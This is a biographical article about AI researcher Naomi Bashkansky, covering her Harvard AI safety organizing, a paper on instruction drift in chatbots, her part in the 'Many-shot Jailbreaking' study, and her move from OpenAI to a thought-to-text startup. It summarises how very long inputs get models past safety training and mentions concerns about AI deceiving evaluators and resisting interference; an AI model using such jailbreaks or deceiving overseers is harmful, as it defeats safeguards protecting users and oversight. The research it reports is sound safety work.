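# Naomi Bashkansky: Harvard AI safety organizer, alignment researcher and brain-computer interface researcher

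## How she came to AI safety, and her work in the Harvard student team

Naomi Bashkansky is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who studied computer science at Harvard and now works at Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn recordings of brain activity into text. She started there as a founding researcher on 24 July 2026, the day after she resigned from OpenAI, as Bashkansky (2026) wrote in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. Before joining OpenAI, she helped run Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) and co-authored research on how chatbots come to ignore their instructions or safety training.

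AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The Harvard students' concerns, according to AISST's *Our Mission*, include criminals using AI to design chemical or biological weapons, people gradually handing decisions to machines until they can no longer steer events, and an AI developing its own goals in training and acting on them against humans.

That last worry belongs to alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment is difficult because a modern model's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. Engineers set up a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and a training process changes the numbers until the outputs score well. The network may still have learned something different from what the engineers intended.

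Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it gives the outputs it does. AISST (2024) described an interpretability study that one of its members, Oam Patel, contributed to. The researchers found that chatbots keep internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class, which the user doesn't see. When the researchers set the estimate of class to "low", the model became more likely to recommend cheap flights in answer to the same question.

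### From chess to AI safety

Before working on AI safety, Bashkansky was a competitive chess player. She won Washington state's kindergarten championship and told a local reporter that she liked the game because she liked "to win trophies and dollars", a line she repeated years later for Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning*. She later won a world school championship for girls under 13, according to Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text*. In September 2017, in her first year of high school, she won the North American championship for girls under 20, which earned her the title of Woman International Master, the second-highest title reserved for women, according to Bellevue School District's *Newport student wins North American Junior Girls U20 Chess Championship* (2017). Sources differ slightly on her age. *00后天才少女官宣，已离开openAI加入脑机接口创企*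 (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that she competed from age five to 15 and received the title after that. Her family's chess blog gives her age as 14 in *North American Junior Girls U20 Champion!* (2017), posted on the last day of the tournament.

The fullest account of how she came to AI safety is also 智东西's, which draws on her blog. At 12 she came across the idea of superhuman AI and thought it one of the more entertaining ideas on the internet. At 18 she entered Harvard, where a course introduced her to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, and she read *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than people would have reason to gather resources and resist interference for almost any final goal, so a mistake in the goal could be disastrous and very hard to undo. 智东西 doesn't say whether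 GPT-3 made this argument feel less hypothetical to her. A member of the class of 2025, she started at Harvard in autumn 2021, about a year before ChatGPT brought AI safety to a mass audience and a few months before some fellow students set up a group to work on it.

### How the student team worked

Alexander Davies, then an undergraduate, founded the Harvard student team in spring 2022 under the name Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST). He told The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, that he had been doing machine-learning research when he came across arguments that increasingly powerful AI might be a serious danger. According to the group's founding post, *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022), he and a few others had already spent a semester on outreach about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They gave away copies of a book on the subject, ran reading groups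 and hosted weekly dinners. Then they individually emailed the people they knew to be interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined.

The team's stated aim was to get Harvard undergraduates into technical AI safety careers, and the organizers drew their plan as a funnel that ended with more safety researchers. Members had to be considering a career in alignment. They met over dinner on Monday evenings for two hours and spent about half of that time reading in silence, with no homework. The organizers liked this format because everyone had done the reading before the discussion and busy students didn't have to prepare. After three months, the team had a little over 15 active members.

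In autumn 2022 the team and its sister group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grew quickly. Their organizers described the term in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong that Bashkansky's profile there lists among her own. Their introductory fellowship, a course of weekly reading groups, drew over 230 applicants. They enrolled about 130 in 13 groups, and about 60 were still attending when the post came out. The organizers extended an existing seven-week curriculum to ten weeks of two-hour meetings so that participants could again do all the reading during meetings. All but one of the group leaders had done research on the topic they taught, and most were doctoral students. The organizers also paired 20 students with research mentors, ran two retreats for a total of 85 people, and opened an office near Harvard's campus.

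The post also reports what went wrong. Many more people dropped out at MIT, where the group had no office and had started later in the term. Participants often named interpretability as their favourite part of the course, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many had left. The mentored research began only in late October, so most of the students did little of it. The organizers thought they had spent too much effort on beginners and too little on the engineering skills and advanced reading that committed members wanted.

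In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that the team had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, plus roughly 50 students in the fellowship. About a year later, Harvard Magazine reported that about 60 undergraduate and graduate students were doing research and reading there. The two reports count different things, so they don't show whether the team grew or shrank.

Harvard Magazine mentions an unnamed philanthropic donor who paid for the team's office and operations. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended $151,678 to lease office space for the team. The grant went to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local organisation that supports AI safety work. The Initiative later received $550,000 for education and outreach to Harvard students, listed in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023), and $1,170,000 for the running costs of the Harvard and MIT groups,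 listed in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024). A further $387,741, described in Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building*, supported the Initiative's general outreach and teaching, including the two student groups. The four grants total about $2.26 million, a large sum for a club that Harvard did not yet officially recognise in early 2024, though the Harvard team's own share is unknown.

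### What Bashkansky did there

In autumn 2022 Bashkansky took on her first recorded job in the team, organizing weekly socials at the office where newcomers to alignment could meet people with more experience. By that December she described herself, in a reply to a prospective student on LessWrong, as a sophomore "helping run HAIST". No account of the team's founding names her. The 2022 announcement thanks three other people without whom the team would not have existed, and the Crimson calls Davies the founder.

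By early 2024 she was the team's director of technical programs, though no public account says when she was appointed. In that post she co-ran the semester-long introductory reading group on technical research. The topics listed on AISST's website give an idea of what such a group covers. They include interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Another topic is goal misgeneralization, in which a system behaves well in training because its goal happens to match the intended one there, but pursues the wrong thing in new situations. The list also includes "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out even when no human can check the answer.

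This is hard for a beginner. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* asks participants to know the basics of machine learning already, including how training adjusts a network. For students without that background, Bashkansky's other program offered weekend sessions, which she led, that taught members enough machine learning to start on research. She and her fellow organizers had complained of a similar gap in 2022. There is no record of how many students attended the sessions or what they did afterwards.

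In the first term of her second year at Harvard, she took a graduate computer science class. From May to August 2023 she was a quantitative research intern at the trading firm Jane Street in New York, according to Icebreaker Labs' copy of her LinkedIn profile. That autumn she joined a professor and a doctoral student in measuring how chatbots drift from their instructions. In January 2025 she took leave from Harvard to join OpenAI.

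### Her advice, and the hope of a Boston hub

The LessWrong reply of December 2022 is the earliest statement of her views in her own words. A student Harvard had just admitted, who wanted to work on technical alignment, had asked where to study. Bashkansky thought MIT's classes prepared students for alignment work somewhat better but took more time. She wrote that Harvard's course prerequisites were mostly suggestions, and that a short email to the professor would get round them. She recommended putting a little effort into applying to MIT, Stanford and perhaps Harvey Mudd, a science college in California, because it would be a pity to discover a better fit months too late. Overall, she expected Harvard to be at least as good a choice. Her advice was sensible and even-handed, although she was helping to run the Harvard group and offered in the same message to introduce the student to its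 members.

She also expected Boston and Cambridge to become a hub for alignment within a couple of years, and added, "I intend to help make it one". The area did develop as a place to learn the subject. The grants of 2023 and 2024 kept both student groups going. In early 2024 Gabriel Wu, who by then directed the Harvard team, complained that no Harvard class treated AI safety the way the team's members thought of it. In autumn 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a graduate course that did, *CS 2881R* (2025). One of his students, Jay Chooi, was helping to run the student team at the time, according to a post by Chooi, Siwek and Wang for the class.

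The area's pull was weaker as a place to work, and the hub Bashkansky had in mind came to look more like a place where people trained and then left. When AISST reviewed its members' research in the summer of 2024, it found them in San Francisco, New York, London, Washington, Cambridge in Massachusetts and Cambridge in England. Bashkansky started a job at OpenAI in the San Francisco Bay Area in January 2025.

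### Deception, and the duty to work on AI

When Harvard Magazine interviewed her in early 2024, Bashkansky was worried about systems that might make decisions and act by themselves in 5, 10 or 15 years, not about the models of the day. "How do we make sure that AI is not deceiving humans?" she asked. Davies and his deputy, Max Nadeau, had told the Crimson a year earlier that more powerful systems might learn to deceive the people who evaluate them. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers rewards whatever the raters approve of, so a convincing falsehood can earn the same approval as the truth, and more rating does not help much. This is one reason to care about interpretability, her main research interest at the time, because looking inside the network gives researchers some evidence that does not depend on the model's answers. Her timetable turned out to be too slow, as AI agents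 were in everyday use by 2026.

Bashkansky thought people like her had a duty to work on the problem, judging by a conversation Wu recalled for Harvard Magazine. In 2023 he told her that he would probably end up in academia rather than hands-on AI safety work. She replied, as he remembered it, that academia might be more comfortable but "it's your duty as one of the few people in the world" with the power to make change to use it. Wu came to agree, and he was planning a career in AI safety when he spoke to the magazine.

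Her argument has three steps. Very few people can affect how AI develops. Able computer science students at a leading university, starting their careers just as the models are improving fast, are among them. And people who can affect something so important ought to do so, even if they would enjoy something else more. Most people accept the last step in smaller cases, such as a strong swimmer who sees a child in trouble. The argument's weak point is the word "affect". The swimmer knows how to help, but a student who goes into AI may make it safer or may help to bring dangerous systems sooner, and largely the same power lets them do either.

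The student team's founders raised this objection themselves. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* grants that the group could introduce AI to students who later do research that leads to harmful systems, and that it might speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The founders replied that their technical training was for students who had already finished an introductory course, which would cover the risks. Someone who only wanted to build powerful models would first have to spend weeks learning why that might go badly, and would probably lose interest or change their mind.

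That reply was weaker by the end of 2022 than it had been in the spring. From their experience that autumn, the organizers concluded that recruitment went best when they stressed how interesting the technical problems were and said less about their moral importance. They also wanted to move the popular technical material earlier in the course, before people dropped out. Both changes are sensible ways to attract and keep students, but they also bring in more of the students the objection is about, who like the puzzles and care little about the danger.

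A sincere interest in safety does not settle the matter either, because some safety research also makes AI products better. The standard example is learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers developed to make models follow people's wishes. It also helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. The Harvard and MIT organizers held a debate on whether such research did more good than harm. Guests at their retreats included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most advanced models, so a keen student from the reading group could make contacts that might lead to a job at such a company.

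Someone who shares Bashkansky's view can answer that the companies will build these systems whether or not a few dozen Harvard students join them, and that it is better if some of the people working there are worried. The strength of this answer depends on how much a junior safety researcher can change inside a firm under pressure to ship. Nadeau told the Crimson that competition could push organisations to deploy dangerous models early even when their leaders recognise the risk. If he is right, the duty may be real but hard to fulfil inside a company. People might also fulfil it at a university. Most of those who taught the team's introductory course in 2022 were doctoral students, and Bashkansky was doing safety research with a Harvard professor the same year she warned Wu off academia.

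The team's record contains evidence for both sides. After the summer of 2024, AISST counted over 24 technical papers and policy works that its members had released since 1 June. They include methods for making models harder to misuse, several interpretability papers, and a proposal for licensing large AI projects. One member had interned at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and another was about to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. But Samuel Marks, who had organized the large introductory course in 2022, was by then a safety researcher at Anthropic, and a doctoral student was on leave at OpenAI.

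The count is generous because it includes postdoctoral researchers and people who had already left Harvard, and a few of the papers concern medical imaging and have little to do with AI safety. It also doesn't show how much members learned from the team and how much they already knew; AISST itself says that many arrive well equipped. Still, it is good evidence that the team had become a gathering place for people who did this research. It doesn't measure Bashkansky's work as an organizer, because AISST does not mention her in its review and nobody has traced any of the papers to the programs she ran.

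## Research as a student: instruction drift and "Many-shot Jailbreaking"

In autumn 2023, Bashkansky joined computer science professor Martin Wattenberg and doctoral student Kenneth Li, who wanted to find out how long chatbots keep following their instructions. Frequent users have seen chatbots stop following instructions during long conversations. Wattenberg told Harvard Magazine that such impressions are "just anecdotes", and he was pleased that the project had measured the problem.

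Li, Liu and colleagues published the findings in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). Bashkansky is the third of the paper's seven authors. They don't say who did what, but their test data is under the account name "Naomibas" on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, so she probably helped assemble it.

### How the team measured drift

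Instruction drift is a chatbot's gradual failure, over a long conversation, to follow the instructions it started with. Those instructions come from the system prompt, text that a developer places before the conversation to guide the chatbot's behaviour. A system prompt might set the language of the replies, give the chatbot a personality or rule out certain subjects. Some contain safety rules, and Li and colleagues warned that a chatbot that drifts away from those becomes easier to misuse.

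To measure drift, the researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. In one example, the first chatbot is told to be very happy and respond with lots of joy, and the second is told to always reply in French. The first opens with a question about celebrity culture, and they talk for eight rounds, each sending one message per round. The researchers then go back to each round, replace the first chatbot's message with a test question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?") and have the second chatbot answer that instead. A short program estimates the probability that the answer is in French, so a score near 0 means the chatbot has stopped following its instruction. The test questions never enter the original conversation, so they can't affect later rounds.

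The team wrote 100 system prompts, each with its own test and scoring program. Some set a format or a character, and others gave the chatbot a fact to remember. The researchers averaged the scores over 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts. The largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 drifted significantly within the eight rounds. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its score still fell by 10%.

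The second chatbot also began to follow the first one's instruction, which an attacker might be able to exploit. In the French example, its replies would become joyful as well as switching to English. Drift still appeared when the first chatbot had no system prompt, so a competing instruction can't be the only cause.

Scoring by program makes the test easy to run and repeat, but limits it to rules that a program can check. Two copies of one chatbot also don't talk the way a chatbot and a person do. For example, a person might notice the chatbot drifting from its instructions and complain.

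### Attention as the suspected cause

A chatbot produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, components of the network called attention heads give a weight to every earlier token, and each head's weights add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the next step. If a head spread its weights evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get half of the total weight in a 200-token conversation and a tenth in a 1,000-token conversation.

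Li and colleagues tracked the system prompt's share of attention in a smaller Llama 2 model across 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply after the other speaker's next message. If attention had spread evenly over the growing text, the share would have declined smoothly, so length alone did not explain the pattern.

Their explanation is geometric. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. In a simplified model, they proved that the chatbot's own words stay close to a narrow cone of directions set by the system prompt. Another speaker's words can point elsewhere and widen the cone, so the prompt makes up a shrinking share of what the chatbot works from. The simplified model leaves out several components of a real network, and the authors acknowledged that they had only seen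 attention to the prompt and obedience to it fall together.

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share. It replaces that share, $\pi$, with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. For example, if the share has fallen to 4% and $k$ is 0.5, the method raises it to 20% (the square root of 0.04 is 0.2), and the rest of the conversation drops from 96% to 80%. A smaller $k$ raises the prompt's share more. The method needs no retraining, but it does need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial chatbot.

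Split-softmax also reduces some of the model's general ability. Stronger settings lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The researchers compared split-softmax with two existing methods at equal losses on the exam. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages, and the other runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Overall, split-softmax preserved the instructions at least as well as either method. But its advantage over repetition came early in the conversation, and repetition did better in the later rounds, where drift is worst. Repetition therefore looks like the more practical fix for a developer who can spare the extra text. The comparison was small, with five system prompts and one model.

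### What later studies found

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are out of date, and most newer models are much better at keeping a simple rule. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven recent models a standing rule, then continued the conversation with requests that made the rule awkward to follow. On average, the models completed the task and kept the rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 62.4% and fell ten points over the conversation.

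Models still follow instructions less reliably as conversations get longer. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models over 50 turns, using instructions taken from real chats and given by the user, not in a system prompt. Accuracy on a single instruction fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12%. When the user added instructions along the way, the average fall was 63%, partly because three instructions are harder to follow than one.

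Personalities seem to fade faster than simple rules. Leins, Haase and colleagues (*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, 2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who tells a friend about the school day. Other chatbots rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the decline by 35–38%. Telling the model which behaviours had faded slowed it by 87%, but nothing stopped it. Playing a character quite unlike a model's usual behaviour is probably harder than following a simple rule such as replying in French.

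Researchers disagree about whether drift continues indefinitely. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared three open models' predictions with those of a stronger model given the same goal and conversation. The gap leveled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it. However, their conversations lasted only about ten turns, and the student in the 2026 experiment was still losing symptoms at turn 28. Drift may level off in some tasks, but it is not safe to assume that it will in long conversations.

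Models can also fail in long conversations for reasons other than drift. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that leading models did 39% worse on average when users revealed a task over several messages instead of all at once. The models tended to attempt a solution too early and then stick with it.

Later work partly supports the attention explanation. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small open models two different prompts followed by identical text, and found that the difference between the models' internal states shrank as the text grew. In a network at an early stage of training, adding attention to the prompt stopped the shrinkage, which is better evidence of a cause than two quantities falling together. Xiang also found that attention weights alone are a poor guide, because trained models put a lot of weight on tokens that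 carry no information particular to the prompt. This weakens the 2024 paper's evidence from falling attention weights, but not the general idea. Xiang attributes the prompt's fading influence to the growing length of the text, while Li's team attributes it to the other speaker's words.

The word "forgetting" fits less well, because in 88.6% of the failures that Zhu and Yuan recorded, the model could still state the rule correctly when asked. Weak attention to the prompt could still explain these failures, since a direct question might make the model attend to the rule again. But the result means that a developer can't check for drift by asking a chatbot what its instructions are.

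### Her part in "Many-shot Jailbreaking"

Bashkansky's other paper from that period, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), is better known. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in April 2024, and it appeared later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* found that very long inputs exposed a weakness in models' safety training that standard further training did not remove.

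She is fourteenth of the 34 authors. Her affiliations on the paper are Harvard and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California, that hosts AI safety researchers and fellowships. They do not include Anthropic. According to the contribution statement in Anthropic's April 2024 version, *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, Cem Anil conceived and led the project. Bashkansky, Rylan Schaeffer and Samuel Svenningsen ran the experiments on models from OpenAI, Meta and the French company Mistral.

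Those experiments mattered because "Many-shot Jailbreaking" made a claim about language models in general. If the researchers had tested only Claude, readers could have attributed the weakness to something specific to Anthropic's training, and other companies could have ignored it. Each of these companies trains its own models, so a weakness common to all the models probably comes from something they share. The results also gave Anthropic a reason to warn its competitors. The statement credits Ethan Perez of Anthropic with helping to reproduce the effect on other companies' models at an early stage, so the idea of looking beyond Claude did not begin with these three.

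In machine learning papers, the first authors have usually done most of the work, the last have supervised it, and those in the middle have often done one specific part. Schaeffer, whose name comes directly before Bashkansky's, calls himself "very much a middle author" on his own page about *Many Shot Jailbreaking*. He says he ran tests on open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral's and helped Anil reply to reviewers. If his account is complete, Bashkansky or Svenningsen, or both, ran the tests on OpenAI's models, but no source gives a more detailed breakdown. It is fair to credit her with helping to show that the problem was widespread, but not with discovering it.

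### The decision to publish

Anthropic released a description of the attack along with the warning, and explained why in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post on its website. It had already briefed academics and competing developers in confidence, and it hoped wider publicity would bring a fix sooner. The attack was also simple enough that other people would probably find it soon, if they hadn't already. Anthropic thought that models at the time could not yet cause catastrophic harm but later ones might, so it was better to deal with the flaw while the stakes were low.

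The obvious objection to publishing the attack is that it helps people who want to misuse the models and could not have found the method themselves. Deep Ganguli, who wrote the statement on broader impacts in *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, conceded that malicious users could easily adopt the attack and that a complete fix might be impossible. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the disclosure in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024), with an AI-written summary that describes the safety risks as significant.

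The private briefings gave developers a head start, which is standard good practice when someone finds a security flaw. But once the companies best placed to fix the problem knew about it, publication added less protection. It could still help by bringing in researchers Anthropic had not briefed, and by telling businesses that the products they were buying had this weakness. It could do little for copies of open models that people had already downloaded, because the developer can't repair those remotely. Meta and Mistral, two of the three companies whose models Bashkansky's group tested, release open models.

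On balance, the decision to publish was reasonable in 2024. A simple attack would not have stayed secret for long, and Ganguli could still write that there was minimal use of these models in defence, healthcare and infrastructure. The argument that the stakes were low has held up least well, because it applied only to the models of that time. As of late 2026, leading developers protect their strongest models with extra safeguards, but none of these completely prevents jailbreaks. Bashkansky has made no known public comment on the decision.

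### Constellation and Anthropic

The Constellation affiliation probably comes from the Astra Fellowship, which a copy of Bashkansky's LinkedIn profile lists for January and February 2024. Constellation had advertised the programme for about 20 people, who would do AI safety research in Berkeley with experienced advisers. It ran from 8 January to 1 April, though the dates were flexible, and Constellation paid for housing and travel and gave fellows a stipend. Her two months fit that schedule and ended shortly before Anthropic released the paper. Perez, who had helped to launch the jailbreaking project, was one of the fellowship's advisers that winter. She may have joined the project through him, though no source lists him as her adviser.

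Over 80% of the first group of fellows went on to full-time work in AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. The figure is weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, because the program selected people who already wanted to do such work. Bashkansky had been helping to run the Harvard student team for more than a year.

The same profile lists a summer 2024 internship at the US government's AI Safety Institute, a job at Anthropic in October and November 2024 as an "Auto Alignment Research Trainer", and then a policy fellowship at the research organisation RAND until she joined OpenAI. The profile copy is the only source for the Anthropic job. The title suggests she helped train AI systems to do alignment research, but nothing public describes her duties, her hours or whether she was an employee or a contractor. No source shows that she held a research post there.

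## From OpenAI's alignment team to Conduit

Bashkansky held two policy posts, one before and one after her short job at Anthropic. From May to August 2024, she was an intern at the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. From November 2024, she was a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, which advises governments. No source describes what she did in either post.

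Bashkansky joined OpenAI's alignment team as a resident in January 2025, 智东西 reports. A residency is a paid, fixed-term research post for someone new to a field, who works alongside permanent staff and often has the chance of a permanent job afterwards. She stayed for about 18 months. No source says whether OpenAI made her post permanent, or whether she has finished the Harvard degree she interrupted to go there.

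### Her work at OpenAI

Little of her research at OpenAI is public. Journalists have reported that she worked on alignment and model safety, but they haven't named any of her papers or experiments.

At OpenAI, Bashkansky helped create the alignment research blog, according to 智东西. She announced it on LessWrong the day it opened in December 2025, in *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*. She wrote that when she joined the team, she found more safety research than she had expected. Much of it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, and most of the company's researchers weren't on LessWrong. She hoped that an easier outlet would encourage them to share more. The blog's first post, *Hello World*, likens it to a lab notebook for ideas that are too early or too narrow for a full paper. The blog has since published technical notes and an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's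 chief scientist, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

The launch drew an objection on LessWrong. The opening post at first said the company researched how to develop and deploy increasingly capable AI, in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement, or building better versions of itself. One reader had expected a safety team to ask whether anyone could do this safely, and to argue against it if not. Someone at OpenAI agreed that the company should not build such a system if it couldn't do so safely, and OpenAI amended the post. Another OpenAI safety researcher argued that the best way to find out whether it can be done safely is to watch one attempt, try to fix the problems that appear, and publish the evidence if the fixes fail. The researcher conceded that this is riskier than settling the question in advance. It also works only if the company will stop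 when its safety researchers say so, and the same doubt applies to Bashkansky's early view that capable people have a duty to work on AI.

智东西 reports that she also helped make a presentation about artificial general intelligence for new employees and advised the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, on its AI resilience programme. The programme funds work on engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thanks her among 16 people in the main acknowledgements of *Resilience in the age of AI*, which confirms that she contributed but not how much. He writes there that OpenAI's early team saw technical alignment as the main thing AI needed to benefit society, and that he now thinks it is only one part.

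### Why she left

Bashkansky said she joined Conduit for its vision, its people and its research problems. In a passage quoted by Ynetnews, she wrote that at OpenAI "you can only work on a narrow slice of The Problem", and that the existing architecture constrains even that. At Conduit, she could work on many parts of the system at once, including encoding brain signals and learning more from limited data. She also guessed that the company could be worth over $1 trillion if it became a general platform for reading from and writing to the brain. Sunil (2026) reports in *OpenAI researcher Naomi Bashkansky leaves company to build 'telepathy' at Conduit* that Conduit had not disclosed a funding round or a valuation by August 2026.

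None of the three reasons is a complaint about safety at OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, left around the same time, but nothing connects the two departures.

Conduit's idea was already familiar at OpenAI. In January 2026 OpenAI had invested in another brain-computer interface company, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promised a "natural, human-centered way" to interact with AI. Bashkansky's post quotes a 2017 essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who thought merging with AI was probably the best case for humanity.

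Bashkansky is a founding researcher of Conduit. CTech's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy* gives her that title but also mistakenly calls her a co-founder. Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel founded the company in 2024, according to Wright's *This Startup Will Pay You $50 to Let AI Read Your Mind* (2026), and she joined two years later.

### From brain recordings to text

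Thought-to-text means using recordings of brain activity to predict the words a person has in mind. Conduit records this activity non-invasively, from outside the skull. Bashkansky argues that this is the only practical way to get enough data, because few people want a chip in their brain.

Conduit first collects examples by paying people $50 to $55 to converse with a chatbot for two hours while wearing a four-pound helmet studded with electrodes, as Wright describes. They type or speak about anything they like. According to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*, the company recorded about 10,000 hours from thousands of people in six months of 2025 and believes this is the largest dataset of its kind.

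Each recording comes with the words the participant produced. Software turns those words into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The model then learns to predict the vector from the brain recording, so its output can capture the gist without matching any of the words. In one example Conduit published, "the room seemed colder" came out as "there was a breeze even a gentle gust".

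Finally, a language model uses context to infer what the brain signal leaves unclear. Bashkansky compares this to satellite navigation in a city, where the signal is too noisy to give an exact position but a map and a planned route narrow it down. If the brain signal suggests confusion and the screen shows a poorly labeled graph, the user probably wants better labels.

The last step also makes the system hard to judge. A good language model can often predict what someone will say next from the context alone, so the system could produce a plausible sentence while using little of the brain signal. A fair test would compare the full system with the same language model given only the context.

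Conduit's staff gave more details in a Hacker News discussion, a copy of which is on frontpage. Von Stengel said that the model began to work on new people only after the dataset included more than 500 individuals. The company normally tests the model on people whose recordings it has not trained on, a demanding test that suits a product for strangers. The model's predictions were 20–25% better for people on whom it had already trained for ten or more hours. Popper added that the headset's weight and discomfort were among the first topics the model decoded well. Participants evidently mentioned them a lot, and the model is better at decoding ideas that come up often.

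### The scaling claim

Bashkansky's main reason to expect rapid progress is a trend in Conduit's results. The company measures how closely the predicted vector matches the target with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. She reports that the similarity rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of hours of data. In symbols, with $s$ for similarity and $h$ for hours,

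$$s = a + b\log_{10} h,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants, so every tenfold increase in data adds the same amount, $b$.

As an invented example, if the similarity were 0.20 after 1,000 hours and 0.30 after 10,000, the line would reach 0.40 at 100,000 hours. The first gain of 0.10 would take 9,000 more hours. The second would take 90,000, or four and a half years at Conduit's 2025 pace of 10,000 hours every six months.

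The company doesn't plan to keep to that pace. In the Hacker News discussion, an employee estimated from early results that 50,000 to 70,000 hours would be enough for a model that works for consumers, and proposed copying the collection centre in other cities. Bashkansky accepts that noise in the recordings will eventually limit accuracy, but thinks the limit is still some way off for most types of recording. Even if she is right, the trend doesn't show how much similarity a useful product needs.

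"We're in the GPT-2 era," she wrote. GPT-2 was a 2019 OpenAI model that could write convincing paragraphs but couldn't stay coherent for long. Much larger successors, trained on much more text, became today's chatbots. The comparison fits the pattern of improvement with scale, but it fits the supply of data less well, because the text for GPT-2's successors was largely already on the internet, while Conduit has to bring people in and pay them by the session.

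### The evidence so far

Conduit has published no overall performance figures for free-form thought, according to WorldPing's *Inside the race to create AI telepathy*, a summary of a CryptoSlate report. No outside group has reported testing Conduit's models. The public evidence is therefore the company's own account of the trend and a few sample sentences it chose.

Meta has released more, including the training code for its Brain2Qwerty v2 system, so other researchers can check the method. The system gets 61% of words right on average, against 8% for other non-invasive methods, according to Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026). For the best participant, it got 78% of words right, and more than half of the sentences had at most one wrong word. Meta trained the system on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each typed for ten hours in a magnetoencephalography (MEG) device,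 which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces.

The two companies' results can't be compared directly, because Meta counts correct words while Conduit scores closeness of meaning. Meta's volunteers were also typing, so the signal may have included the brain's plans for moving the fingers, which a person who is only thinking would not produce. Conduit sensibly mixes typed and spoken sessions, partly to stop its model from relying on planned movements. It found that training on typing improved the decoding of speech, which is encouraging if it holds up.

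In Meta's work, accuracy also rose linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so the trend Bashkansky describes is plausible even without Conduit's figures. But MEG machines are too large and expensive for everyday use.

### Her forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2035

Bashkansky expects thought to become the main way people talk to their AIs within "a couple years". She illustrated this with three scenes, which she considers optimistic but highly plausible.

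In 2027 she puts on a headband at Conduit's office and reviews what Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did overnight. Every ten seconds, Conduit's model turns her vague reactions into instructions and sends them to Codex, such as to relabel a graph or rewrite a paragraph. She doesn't recite sentences in her head. While she makes coffee, a passing thought about the next day's lunch with a job candidate leads Codex to update a graph she might want to show.

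By 2030 AI companies train their models to take Conduit's encoded brain signals as input without turning them into text first, so that users can convey mental images. Conduit has also begun work on surgical implants for sharper readings and on "write" technology, which sends information into the brain. By 2035 AI feels like a sixth sense or an extra limb, and the write technology has made her own thinking faster even with the AI switched off.

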